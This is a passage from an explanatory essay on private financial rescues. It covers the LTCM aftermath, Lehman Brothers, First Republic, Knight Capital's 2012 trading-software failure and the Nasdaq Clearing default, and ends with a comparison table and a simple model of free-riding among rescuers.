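He had no list of these loans, so he reconstructed them from records of payments through the Fed's transfer system. If Bank A sent Bank B $10 million on Tuesday, and Bank B sent back $10,001,527.78 on Wednesday, he took this to be a loan at 5.5%. He identified 781,675 loans in 1998. He then compared nine commercial banks from the consortium with other banks that borrowed regularly, 164 banks in all.

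He studied how much the nine banks borrowed in the days before the rescue, rather than the rates they paid. A lender who sees a 1% chance that a bank will fail overnight would need an annual interest rate of more than 3,600% to cover the risk. In practice nobody lends on such terms, so a bank whose survival is in serious doubt can't borrow at all.

Between 18 and 23 September, the nine banks borrowed somewhat less than other very large banks, though the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. They also lent more, and accepted interest rates about 0.05 percentage points lower to do so. A bank refused credit would have kept its cash. Furfine concluded that the nine had chosen to borrow less, perhaps to hold safer assets, and that lenders never seriously doubted their solvency.

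Lenders might have stayed calm only because they expected the government to rescue the nine banks. Furfine calculated that if a bank's chance of failing overnight had risen by just 1 in 20,000, and the bank would pay at most a quarter of a percentage point in extra interest, lenders would have needed to be more than 86% sure of a government rescue. He thought they were unlikely to be that confident, because a 1991 law had made such rescues harder.

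This finding does not contradict McDonough's argument that a fire sale would disrupt markets, because overnight loans between banks reveal little about such disruption. He never claimed that the creditor banks were about to fail. The finding does count against a stronger defence of the Fed, that it saved some of the country's largest banks from collapse.

To look for harmful effects, Furfine compared the rates banks paid from 24 September to the end of the year with those in the first half. If lenders thought the Fed had become more willing to protect big institutions, they should have charged those institutions less. Large, complex banks that were not involved in the LTCM affair paid 4.20 basis points less than he otherwise expected (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). That saved about $117 on an overnight loan of $100 million. Compared with other very large banks, the nine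 creditor banks paid 3.82 basis points more.

He suggested that the lower rates may have come from lenders concluding that the Fed would help large banks in a future crisis, or from their being impressed that these banks had avoided the hedge fund. The higher rates for the creditor banks fit the second explanation better, since a promise to protect large banks should have helped them too. But the higher rates could also mean that lenders had expected a public rescue and were disappointed that the banks had to pay for the rescue themselves.

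The discounts are also smaller than they first appear, because they are relative to other banks. In the same calculation, a typical active borrower's rate rose by 7.39 basis points compared with the market average. So large, complex banks apparently paid about 3 basis points more than in the first half of the year, while most other banks paid about 7 more. Nervous lenders may have preferred large, familiar banks that autumn, regardless of what they thought of the Fed.

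## Lehman Brothers in 2008 and First Republic in 2023: private rescues that failed

On the evening of Friday 12 September 2008, officials called the heads of twelve large firms to the New York Fed, where the creditors of Long-Term Capital Management had met ten years earlier. The officials wanted the firms to help save Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with about $600 billion of assets. Lehman filed for bankruptcy the following Monday. In March 2023, eleven large banks deposited $30 billion at First Republic, a Californian bank that was losing depositors. First Republic failed less than seven weeks later.

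The firms at the Lehman meetings never paid anything because the sale they had agreed to support fell through. The banks that helped First Republic supplied cash, but the bank also needed capital.

### Cash and capital

A firm needs cash to pay what it owes today, and capital, the owners' stake, to absorb losses. Here is an invented bank, in billions of dollars, that raises 10 in two different ways:

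| | Before | After taking a deposit of 10 | After selling 10 of new shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Loans | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Deposits | 91 | 101 | 91 |
| Capital | 4 | 4 | 14 |

Either way, the bank has 15 in cash for depositors who want to leave. But suppose its loans turn out to be worth 6 less. If it took the deposit, it has 99 of assets and owes 101, so it is insolvent. If it sold shares, it still has 8 of capital.

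As in 1998, supplying capital is riskier for the rescuer than lending, because owners are paid last. A rescuer can also guarantee the firm's debts, promising to pay them if the firm cannot. A guarantee requires no money up front, but the guarantor can lose more than a shareholder, who can lose only the amount invested.

### The Bear Stearns precedent

Bear Stearns, which had declined to pay for the 1998 rescue, suffered a run in March 2008. The New York Fed lent it enough to last the weekend, and JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it. A new company, Maiden Lane, bought $30 billion of Bear's hard-to-sell assets with $29 billion from the New York Fed and $1 billion from JPMorgan. JPMorgan would bear the first $1 billion of any losses, and the Fed would bear the rest.

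JPMorgan also guaranteed Bear's obligations until the merger closed in June. Baxter (2010), the New York Fed's general counsel, testified that other firms kept trading with Bear because of this guarantee.

In the same month the Fed began lending cash directly to securities firms against collateral, so Lehman could borrow from the central bank, which investment banks could not do in 1998. Officials pressed Lehman for six months to find more capital or a buyer. It raised some capital in June, but a Korean bank decided against investing. By 11 September the New York Fed thought Lehman would soon be unable to pay its debts.

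### "Not one penny"

The bankruptcy court appointed an examiner to investigate Lehman's collapse. Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, describes a draft plan that the New York Fed's staff wrote on 10 September. The plan would give the firms no more than two hours' notice of the meeting, and until Sunday night to find enough capital for an orderly winding down. The New York Fed would decide in advance how much it was willing to lend the group, "but not divulge our willingness to do so".

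At the meeting, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told the chief executives that "not one penny" would come from the government. Baxter told Valukas that this was a strategy to make the firms think of 1998, not Bear Stearns, as the model. Timothy Geithner, who headed the New York Fed, later said the government would have helped finance a buyer if one had come forward, so the refusal was at least partly a bluff.

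Christopher Cox, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, thought most of the audience took the claim that there was no government money as a negotiating position and were surprised to find it was true. Lehman's lawyer, Rodgin Cohen, had the impression that the government was playing "a game of chicken", according to *September 2008*, a chapter in the report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up.

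### What the firms would finance

Officials suggested several plans. In one, described in CNNMoney's *Three days that shook the world* (2008), the firms would finance a gradual sale of all Lehman's assets outside bankruptcy. The plan the firms pursued was closer to the Bear Stearns deal, with private banks lending in place of the Fed. A buyer would take most of Lehman and leave behind the property investments it did not want. The consortium would lend to a new company that would buy those investments.

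CNNMoney's *Lehman's books get scrubbed* puts the face value of this property at $40 billion. Specialists from four of the banks thought it was worth about $25 billion. A $25 billion loan would have been fairly ordinary, because the property would have covered it. The other $15 billion was a loss that somebody had to bear, so the firms would in effect have been giving capital. Each firm's share would have been about $1 billion, more than three times what most contributors had paid in 1998.

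The firms agreed to finance the property, but witnesses differ on the amount. Paulson told Valukas it was at least $20 billion, while Baxter testified that it was about $30 billion. Even the lower figure is more than five times the 1998 total. The firms never settled the details, so it is uncertain how much they would have paid.

Baxter and Paulson also had a reason to stress the firms' willingness, since it put the blame for the failure elsewhere. The Commission's chapter states early on that the banks would "fail to agree on a rescue", but later describes an apparent agreement by Saturday night. Cohen's recollection supports the later passage. He told the Commission that officials said to him on Sunday, "We have the consortium, but the British government won't do it." As Lehman's lawyer, he had no obvious motive to make excuses for the officials.

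### Fear, and the hope of public money

In 1998 the creditors had expected losses they could survive, but by September 2008 some of them doubted they would survive at all. By Saturday morning John Thain, the head of Merrill Lynch, believed that Lehman's shortfall was larger than the group would cover and that Merrill would fail next. He called Kenneth Lewis of Bank of America, the other possible buyer for Lehman. Lewis had already told Paulson on Friday that he would not buy Lehman without government support, and by Sunday he had agreed to buy Merrill, which ended any hope that he would return to the Lehman talks.

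JPMorgan, which settled many of Lehman's trades, had also protected itself. On Thursday night it demanded billions of dollars in cash as collateral, and Lehman paid on Friday. That evening JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, joined the other bankers to discuss how to save Lehman.

The firms also had reason to think that Lehman would not be the last to need help. Vikram Pandit of Citigroup asked on Friday night whether they would also discuss the insurer AIG, and Geithner told them to focus on Lehman. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that all but one of the most important firms under pressure that autumn had been at serious risk of failure. A firm at such risk may need to keep its cash. But Bernanke was speaking with hindsight, and the weeks he described included the effects of Lehman's bankruptcy.

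The Bear Stearns deal gave the firms a reason to hold out, since the Fed had taken most of the risk in March and might do so again. They also worried about "financing a sweetheart deal for one of their competitors", as Baxter put it, but they agreed to lend. Hope of public money and fear for their own survival may have reduced their offer, but there is no record of what they would have offered otherwise. Neither explains why the plan collapsed after they had agreed.

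The precedent may have had more influence on Lehman itself. Baxter told the Commission that Lehman's managers "kept thinking that they were going to be bailed out" because they had seen it happen with Bear. In his written testimony, however, he stated that Lehman's leaders had not expected a bailout. According to Channel 4 News' *How Britain could have saved Lehman Brothers*, the heads of Barclays and the British regulator also looked to Washington, agreeing on Saturday morning that Barclays should buy Lehman only with an American guarantee.

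### Barclays and the guarantee

By then Barclays, a British bank, was the only buyer left, and the New York Fed wanted it to guarantee Lehman's trades from the signing of the merger until its completion, as JPMorgan had done for Bear. Without the guarantee, firms that traded with Lehman on Monday would have no protection if the merger failed, so their safest course would be to stop trading with Lehman at once. If enough firms did so, Lehman would lose value every day, and Barclays' shareholders would have more reason to reject the deal.

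Under British rules, those shareholders had to vote before Barclays could give such a guarantee, which might take weeks. The regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), could waive the rule but had never done so. It feared that a guarantee with no clear limit could weaken Barclays enough to harm the British financial system. Its chairman suggested that the New York Fed give the guarantee instead. Alistair Darling, the British finance minister, later confirmed that he had vetoed the purchase. He had wondered why no American bank wanted the deal if it was such a good one.

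Baxter gave two main reasons why the Fed refused. He said the law did not allow it to give an unsecured, unlimited guarantee, and that Lehman had too little collateral to secure one. A guarantee would also have given the other parties poor incentives. Barclays could have completed the purchase if Lehman recovered and abandoned it if Lehman got worse, leaving the Fed to pay. With the Fed behind them, Lehman's shareholders might have voted to stay independent.

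Baxter was "stunned" when the problem emerged on Sunday. He told the Commission that Barclays had always known about the guarantee and that the real obstacle was British discomfort with the purchase. The FSA said it first heard of the guarantee on Saturday night. The dispute affects who deserves the blame, but on either account the rescue lacked a willing guarantor with enough resources to cover Lehman's debts until the sale was complete.

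Barclays' next move supports this explanation. On Tuesday 16 September, the day after Lehman's parent company filed for bankruptcy, Barclays offered to buy nearly all the assets of Lehman's American securities business. By then it could buy the business without guaranteeing everything else.

The economist Laurence Ball thinks the Fed could have prevented the bankruptcy by itself. In a 2018 book quoted in Money and Banking's *Financial Crisis* (2018), he writes that Lehman had "ample collateral for a loan that would have averted its sudden bankruptcy". If he is right, Lehman could have opened on Monday without Barclays or the consortium. Bernanke, however, testified that saving Lehman would have meant breaking the law.

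The Commission's findings partly support Ball. The law required only that a loan be secured to the satisfaction of the Reserve Bank that made it, and the Fed gave the Commission no written analysis showing that Lehman's collateral was too small. On Sunday evening the Fed widened the range of collateral it would accept from securities firms. But it let Lehman's securities business borrow only against collateral the business had held at JPMorgan on Friday, and it lent less against that collateral than it did for other firms.

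Ball's argument is stronger on whether Lehman could have opened on Monday than on whether it could have survived. A loan would have supplied cash, but people also disagreed about how much capital Lehman had. The Commission estimated that Lehman's capital would have been gone if its property was worth only half the stated value. The specialists that weekend valued the property at $25 billion, about 63% of the stated $40 billion. Dimon told the Commission that he still did not know whether Lehman had been solvent. A Fed loan might have kept Lehman open long enough for Barclays' shareholders to vote, but they could still have rejected the purchase.

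### First Republic: $30 billion of deposits

First Republic took deposits from wealthy customers and lent to them at low interest rates, mostly for houses. At the end of 2022 it had $212.6 billion of assets and $176.4 billion of deposits, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of First Republic Bank* (2023). The FDIC insures deposits up to $250,000, and a large share of First Republic's deposits was above that limit.

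Between March 2022 and March 2023, the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from 0.25% to 5%. A mortgage that pays 3% for decades is worth less when new loans pay much more. First Republic's regulatory capital did not reflect most of this loss in value, so supervisors classed the bank as well capitalised. But news reports pointed out that its assets had lost more market value than the bank had in capital.

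Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers overlapped with First Republic's, failed on Friday 10 March 2023. About $25 billion left First Republic that day and another $40 billion the following Monday. Several very large banks were advising clients to move their money out. First Republic borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve and the Federal Home Loan Bank, a government-sponsored lender, and had begun doing so before the eleven banks made their deposits on Thursday 16 March. Those deposits were uninsured, so the eleven banks risked losing money if First Republic failed.

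Customers had mostly wired their money elsewhere, so other banks could have lent it back, but the eleven banks in the consortium replaced only about a third of it. American Banker's *FDIC* describes a study by the agency's staff, which found that First Republic's deposits fell by 36% between 7 and 17 March and would have fallen by nearly 54% without the consortium's $30 billion. The FDIC found that the $30 billion slowed the outflow, which settled down in the week ending 24 March.

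Borrowing replaced much more of the lost money than the consortium did. The accounting firm Wolf & Company's *Highlights of the FDIC Supervisory Report of First Republic Bank* lists $232.9 billion of assets and $104.5 billion of deposits on 31 March. Deposits had fallen by about $72 billion since December, while assets had grown by about $20 billion. First Republic's other funding must therefore have risen by about $92 billion, roughly three times what the consortium provided.

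### Why the cash was not enough

First Republic had survived the first run, but its funding had become expensive. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of mortgages that pay 3%, financed by deposits that cost 1%. It earns $2 billion a year before other expenses. If the depositors leave and the bank borrows the same amount at 5%, it loses $2 billion a year, even if every homeowner pays on time. More loans at 5% would keep the bank open but would not stop the losses.

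On 20 March, First Republic drew up a plan to recover by raising $2 billion of capital, winning back depositors, cutting costs and making fewer new loans. On 24 April it published first-quarter results that revealed how weak it had become, and another run began. It no longer had enough cash or borrowing capacity to meet the withdrawals. California's regulator closed the bank on 1 May, and JPMorgan Chase took over its deposits and assets (ABA Banking Journal, *FDIC*, 2023).

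In June the FDIC estimated the loss to its insurance fund at $15.6 billion. The FDIC reports that the fund had fallen to $121.8 billion by the end of 2023, mainly because of that year's five bank failures. Banks pay premiums into the fund, so the industry ultimately helped cover First Republic's losses through compulsory insurance instead of a voluntary rescue.

The eleven banks had also hoped to calm depositors at other banks. Delaying First Republic's failure by more than six weeks may have helped, much as the clearinghouse's loans to Metropolitan in 1884 postponed its closure until the panic had passed. But public lenders supplied far more money than the consortium did, so it is hard to tell how much the deposits contributed to the calm.

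The deposits failed to rescue First Republic mainly because nobody supplied enough capital to cover the fall in the value of its loans. The insurance fund lost nearly eight times the $2 billion that First Republic had planned to raise, after losses had wiped out the shareholders' stake. The fund's loss is only a rough guide to how much capital the bank needed in March, since part of it may reflect the cost of selling a failed bank quickly.

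The FDIC put more emphasis on the run. In its review, quoted in National Law Review's *FDIC Issues Bank Failure Post Mortem Report* (2023), the agency gave the primary cause as "a loss of market and depositor confidence" after the other banks failed. If that is right, a guarantee of every deposit might have saved First Republic. Customers would have had no reason to leave, and the bank might have kept its low-interest deposits while it waited for the old mortgages to be repaid.

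This fits March well, because depositors were then reacting to another bank's failure. It fits April less well, because withdrawals had been steady for a month and First Republic's own results set off the final run. By then, a guarantee of the deposits would have stopped customers from leaving, but the guarantor would have taken on the bank's losses.

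## Knight Capital in 2012 and Nasdaq Clearing in 2018: rescues in electronic markets

Knight Capital, a share-trading firm in New Jersey, lost about $460 million because its software sent orders by mistake for 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012. The following Monday, six firms put $400 million into Knight in return for the right to most of its shares. This is the closest precedent for a private rescue after an automated system has gone wrong.

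Knight had to find those investors after the loss. In September 2018, when a power trader defaulted at Nasdaq Clearing, a Swedish-regulated clearinghouse, the other members had already paid into a fund to cover such losses.

### How the unwanted orders began

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, described the failure in an order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The failure began in a program that split each customer's order, known as a parent order, into smaller child orders for different exchanges.

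The program contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg sent out child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders without stopping if anyone switched it on.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote code to replace an old function called Power Peg, and they reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated it. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight servers that ran the program, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the missed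 server.

When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same flag started Power Peg. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the server bought 100 at a time, it should have stopped after ten purchases, but without the counter it kept buying.

Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving 397 million shares, while processing 212 customer orders. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks and had sold short $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74. Together these positions were more than four times the $1.5 billion of owners' equity that Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012) reported for the end of June.

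Knight's own trading moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. The final loss was about 7% of the combined value of the positions.

### Forty-five minutes without an off switch

Knight could have caught the error before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

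After the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Its main monitoring tool did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

*Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) reports that the head of the New York Stock Exchange said the exchange contacted Knight within minutes of the opening. However, *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* (2012), a Reuters account in Arab News, reports that it took about ten minutes to trace the orders to Knight, and that Knight took another ten to find the source.

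Knight's engineers then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. They presumably suspected it because Knight had only just installed it. Removing it left the old code on those servers too, so more customer orders activated Power Peg. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market instead of trying to diagnose it.

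Popper (2012) put the loss at roughly "$10 million a minute". At that average rate, a shutdown after ten minutes would have limited it to about $100 million, which Knight could have paid from the $365 million of cash it had reported in June. The loss would probably have been even smaller, because trading volume on the exchange did not peak until 9:58, nearly half an hour after the opening. No investor could have helped in those minutes, because only the people who could disconnect the program had any influence over the size of the positions.

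The SEC thought a second check of the installation could have prevented the episode. It also criticised Knight's response to earlier mistakes. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks kept using test data when the market opened. Knight fixed that fault but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. In 2013 Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

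Exchanges can sometimes make a rescue unnecessary by cancelling erroneous trades. Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, raised the rules on such trades with the SEC's chairwoman that afternoon, hoping for flexibility, but she did not give a view. Goldman Sachs was luckier in 2013, when a software error led it to trade about 1.5 million options contracts within minutes. According to the SEC, the exchanges later cancelled or repriced many of these trades under their rules. Doing so helps the firm that made the error at the expense of those who traded with it in good faith, some of whom may already have bought or sold something else because of those trades.

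### Five days to find the money

| August 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 1st, 9:30 to about 10:15 | Knight's software sends the unintended orders |
| Thursday 2nd | Knight announces a loss of about $440 million |
| Friday 3rd | Emergency financing keeps Knight open for the day |
| Saturday 4th | Citadel, a rival trading firm and hedge fund, walks away from talks |
| Sunday 5th | Citadel returns with a $500 million loan offer, which Knight rejects |
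| Monday 6th | Six investors provide $400 million before the market opens |

Knight first had to sell the shares, because any further move in their prices could have added to the loss. Goldman Sachs bought them at a discount that *Getco Wins Knight With $2 Billion Sweetened Offer* (2012) describes as large. The loss was bigger than it might have been in a slower sale, but its size was now fixed. Potential investors in Knight therefore knew roughly how much money was gone, whereas the bankers who valued Lehman's property in 2008 never knew this about Lehman.

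Knight was still solvent on paper. Its equity at the end of June, minus the $440 million loss, was more than $1 billion. About $430 million of that was goodwill and other intangible assets, which might have been worth little in a failure, but about $600 million would have remained without them.

Knight's immediate problems were that its loss exceeded its cash, its lenders could withdraw their funding from one day to the next, and its customers were leaving. Its share of market-making in Apple shares (standing ready to buy and sell them throughout the day) fell from about 20% to 2% by midday on Friday. Knight said its brokerage subsidiaries had met their regulatory capital requirements at all times, but the SEC later referred to "significant net capital problems".

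A loan might therefore have been enough, and Citadel offered one. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary, the loan would have given Citadel a minority stake in Knight and an interest in its currency-trading business. Knight chose the smaller sum from the other group, although its shareholders lost control of the company as a result. Unlike a loan, the new capital could absorb further losses, which would reassure the firms that traded with Knight.

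The investment bank Jefferies designed the deal and invested alongside the private equity firm Blackstone, the trading firm Getco, and three financial services companies, Stephens, Stifel and TD Ameritrade. Knight issued the investors preferred shares that paid 2% a year and were convertible into ordinary shares at $1.50 each (Knight Capital Group, 2012). The $400 million investment would convert into about 267 million shares, or 73% of the company. The investors also received three board seats.

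These terms were very generous to the investors, even given the risk they took. Knight's shares had closed at $4.05 on Friday and traded at $3.11 on Monday afternoon, after news of the deal. At that price, 267 million shares were worth about $830 million, twice what the investors had paid that morning. The investors could not have sold so many shares without driving the price down, and without their money Knight might not have opened on Monday.

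The Stock Exchange's rules would normally have required Knight's shareholders to vote on such a large issue of shares. Knight used an exception for companies that would be in serious danger if they had to wait for a vote. The exception still required ten days' notice before the investors could convert their shares or vote with them, and the investors refused to wait that long. Knight Capital Group reported that the exchange would file a rule change to cut the wait to as little as five days from the date of the deal. The vote that British regulators would not waive for Barclays in 2008 protected the rescuer's shareholders from taking on another firm's debts, whereas Knight's shareholders owned the firm being rescued and were giving up most of a company that might otherwise have been worth nothing.

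### Why the investors came forward

Some of the investors depended on Knight. Financial Planning's *Knight's Shining Armor* reports that in the previous quarter Stifel had sent Knight 38% of its market orders in shares listed on the New York exchange, and TD Ameritrade 9%. Knight also paid brokers $20 million between April and June for sending it orders. When the firm came up for sale later that year, brokers such as TD Ameritrade worried about whether a new owner would keep up these payments.

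The stock market may have been able to manage without Knight, although Joyce said the list of investors underlined the firm's "critical role in the capital markets". Other firms had taken over most of Knight's trading in Apple by Friday, and on Monday the exchange temporarily moved its duties in more than 500 stocks to Getco. But a sudden bankruptcy would have been more disruptive than a few days of lost business, because it could have left trades unpaid.

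Conditions were also much better than in 2008. The faulty code was Knight's own, so investors had no reason to fear the same error would hit them the next day, and they could afford to spend their cash. Several other firms were interested, including Citadel, the trading firms Virtu and Peak6, and the private equity firms KKR and TPG. Knight's advisers could look for the best offer instead of asking reluctant creditors to share a loss.

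Customers soon came back. On Monday Knight's share of market-making in Apple was 19.4%, almost what it had been before the error. Getco and Virtu both bid for Knight late in the year, and in December it accepted Getco's offer. Fox Business' *Getco to buy Knight Capital in $1.4 billion deal* values the deal at $1.4 billion, rather less than the $2 billion in some headlines. The August investors agreed to take cash for no more than half of their shares, so that other shareholders could have up to $720 million in cash. If there were still about 365 million shares, $1.4 billion was roughly $3.80 per share, more than two and a half times what the investors had paid. The two companies completed the merger on 1 July 2013, according to KCG Holdings' *Knight Capital Group And GETCO Complete Merger* (2013).

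### Who pays when a clearinghouse member fails

A modern clearinghouse stands between the buyer and the seller of each contract. If the price moves against the buyer, he owes the clearinghouse, and the clearinghouse owes the seller. If the buyer cannot pay, the clearinghouse must still pay the seller, so it collects money from its members in advance and draws on it in a fixed order to cover any loss.

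The clearinghouse first uses the defaulter's margin, or deposit, which should cover the loss while the clearinghouse closes or sells his contracts. If the margin runs out, the clearinghouse uses a set amount of its own capital, and then the default fund, to which all the members have contributed.

Suppose a trader with €60 million of margin defaults, and selling his contracts leaves a loss of €100 million. His margin covers €60 million. The clearinghouse then pays €5 million that it has set aside from its own money, and the default fund pays the remaining €35 million. A member that contributed a tenth of the fund loses €3.5 million and has to pay in another €3.5 million to refill it.

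The order matters because the clearinghouse decides how much margin to demand. Low margins attract traders, who pay the clearinghouse fees. If the clearinghouse used the members' money before its own, it could keep the fees from risky traders and leave the members to cover the losses. New York's nineteenth-century clearinghouse had no capital of its own to put at risk.

### The power trader's default

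Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, bought and sold electricity contracts with his own money. He was a member of Nasdaq Clearing, so no bank guaranteed his trades. In September 2018 he had a large bet on the gap between Nordic and German power prices. On 10 September the gap widened by 17 times more than its average move in earlier sessions, according to *Deconstructing default*, by the futures industry body FIA. Aas failed to meet a demand for more margin that day, and Nasdaq declared him in default on 11 September.

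Nasdaq then had to sell his contracts before prices moved further. It held a closed auction and invited only four of the market's 166 members. *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018) explains that Nasdaq chose members it thought could take on a significant part of the position, and kept the auction closed to avoid extreme price movements. If many traders learn that someone must sell, some will sell first and drive down the price. But four bidders provided little competition, and a wider auction might have reduced the loss, though there is no way to tell whether the added competition would have outweighed the effect of such selling.

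| Source of money | Amount used |
|---|---|
| Aas's margin | All of it |
| Nasdaq Clearing's own capital | €7 million |
| Members' default fund | €107 million |

The €114 million was the loss left over after the auction. Nasdaq sent the members notices on Thursday 13 September asking them to refill the fund by the following Monday, and they all did. Members had to pay to remain in the market. Sweetcrude Reports (2018) gives the contributions of two energy companies as about €20 million from Fortum, of Finland, and €5 million from Statkraft, of Norway.

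Refilling the fund took six days from the default, about as long as Knight needed to find its investors. But the money to cover Aas's losses was there from the start, so the traders who had profited from them did not have to wonder whether they would be paid. Nobody had to negotiate a price either. The fund did nothing to save Aas himself, whereas Knight's investors kept Knight in business despite its mistake.

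The division of the loss looks less fair. Fortum paid nearly three times as much as the clearinghouse that had set Aas's margin. Nasdaq's own share was only 6% of the loss, which gave it a weak reason to be careful. Nasdaq Clearing apparently saw the problem, because it replenished its own contribution and added 200 million Swedish kronor (about €19 million) of junior capital, which would absorb losses before the members' fund. The extra capital was to stay in place for 90 days.

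Sweden's financial regulator later gave Nasdaq Clearing a warning and fined it 300 million kronor for failures in how it had supervised Aas and set his margin, as *Nasdaq whacked with $36 million fine over Aas default* reports. At the exchange rate of September 2018, that is about €28 million, or four times the capital Nasdaq itself had lost in the default. The fine therefore did more to punish careless margins than the order in which losses were allocated had done. In *Margin or membership*, six supervisors played down the idea of requiring margin on futures to cover more days of price movements.

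FX Markets' *Nasdaq default came at time of mass margin breaches* found from public disclosures that many other clearing members had margin breaches in the period when Aas defaulted, meaning that their losses exceeded the margin they had deposited. If several of them had also failed to pay, the fund would have had more losses to cover and fewer members left to refill it.

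## When rescuers pay and when they refuse: the cases compared

| Target | Shortage | Time available | Rescuers | Sum | Who stayed out or got no help | Officials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan National Bank, 1884 | Cash | One day | 65 clearinghouse members | $7.5 million | Marine National Bank | No part | Panic barely spread; bank later wound up |
| New York's banks, 1893 | Cash | Seven weeks | 70 clearinghouse members | $41.5 million | Country banks | Tolerated the suspension | No member failed, but the banks suspended payments |
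| Stockbrokers, October 1907 | Cash | An afternoon | Group of banks | $25 million, then $10 million | None recorded | Treasury deposited $25 million in banks | Exchange stayed open |
| Trust companies, November 1907 | Cash, perhaps capital | Two weeks | Other trust companies | $6 million or $25 million | Knickerbocker | Treasury money already spent | Loan repaid, after long runs |
| Long-Term Capital Management, 1998 | Capital | Three days | 14 firms | $3.6 billion | Bear Stearns and Crédit Agricole paid nothing | New York Fed convened, lent nothing | Slow sale; rescuers repaid |
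| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Cash and probably capital | A weekend | 12 firms called in | At least $20 billion, agreed in outline | Bank of America bought Merrill Lynch instead | Convened, refused money and a guarantee | Bankruptcy; nothing paid |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Cash and capital | Five days | 6 firms | $400 million | Citadel, whose loan Knight rejected | No public money | Knight survived and later merged |
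| Nasdaq Clearing, 2018 | A loss to cover | Six days | All members | €107 million | The defaulting trader | Fined the clearinghouse later | Other traders paid in full |
| First Republic, 2023 | Cash and capital | Six days | 11 banks | $30 billion, as deposits | Other banks | Fed lent heavily | Failed within seven weeks |

Lehman and First Republic both failed even though other firms were willing to help. The firms at the Lehman meetings agreed to lend, and eleven banks put money into First Republic. Whether firms will pay is therefore a separate question from whether their money will be enough. The clearest refusals came from the clearinghouse and J. P. Morgan when Knickerbocker needed help in 1907, and from Bear Stearns and Crédit Agricole in 1998.

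### Ten firms and a bill of 60

Suppose ten firms will each lose 12 if a target fails, and a rescue costs 60. The failure would cost them 120 in total, so the rescue is worth paying for. If they split the bill equally, each pays 6 to avoid losing 12.

But each firm would do better still if the other nine paid. They would pay 6.67 each and still come out ahead, so they have good reason to go on without the tenth. The same is true if a second firm drops out, and a third:

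| Firms that pay | Each pays | Each payer's gain | Each free rider's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.00 | – |
| 9 | 6.67 | 5.33 | 12 |
| 8 | 7.50 | 4.50 | 12 |
| 7 | 8.57 | 3.43 | 12 |
| 6 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 12 |
| 5 | 12.00 | 0 | 12 |

A group of six payers can be stable. If one left, the other five would each have to pay 12, which is what they would lose without a rescue, so they would gain nothing by paying and the rescue would end. Each of the six knows this and pays 10 to avoid losing 12. The four firms outside the group pay nothing.

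Every firm would rather be one of those four, so each has a reason to wait until others have committed. A firm that delays its consent to get better terms, or to make others take its share, is a holdout. If all ten hold out, time may run out before six agree.

Even if six firms are willing to pay, they may fail to coordinate. If each firm expects the others to refuse, any firm that offered to pay would have to cover the whole 60 itself to avoid a loss of 12. So it refuses too, and the target fails at a cost of 120. As in a bank run, each firm's choice is sensible given what it expects the others to do.

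In practice, a firm does not know whether its refusal would end the rescue. It should pay if its share of the bill is less than its loss from the failure multiplied by its estimate of the chance that refusing would end the rescue. With a share of 6 and a loss of 12, that chance must be above 50%. With a share of 10 and the same loss, it must be above 83%.

The 1998 rescue took $3.625 billion, and some of the firms thought a default would cost them $300 million to $500 million each. As a rough estimate, if every firm stood to lose $300 million and the payers split the bill equally, at least thirteen had to pay for each to come out ahead. At $500 million, eight would have been enough. This is if the firms expected to get none of their money back. If they expected to get half of it back, only four to seven had to pay.

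Fourteen of the sixteen firms paid, so there was much less free riding than this arithmetic allows. Uncertainty about whether the rescue could survive a refusal may explain part of the difference. A firm that expected to lose half of its $300 million contribution, and feared losing $400 million in a default, was better off paying if it thought there was at least a 38% chance that its refusal would make the rescue fail. The firms also had business with the New York Fed, which was watching who paid.

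The ten firms in the example all lose the same amount. Suppose instead that two of them lose 40 each and the other eight lose 5 each, which still makes 120. An organiser can now raise the 60 by asking just the two large losers for 30 each. Neither can expect the other to pay the full 60, since that is more than the 40 the other would lose. If one refused, the missing 30 could be replaced only by persuading several small firms to give up almost everything they would save. The eight small firms still benefit without paying, but the organiser has fewer firms to persuade and knows whose money is needed.

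### Links that give banks a reason to help

Banks might want to be exposed to one another's failures. Leitner (2005) argues in *Financial Networks* that links between banks can spread a failure but also give lucky banks a reason to save unlucky ones.

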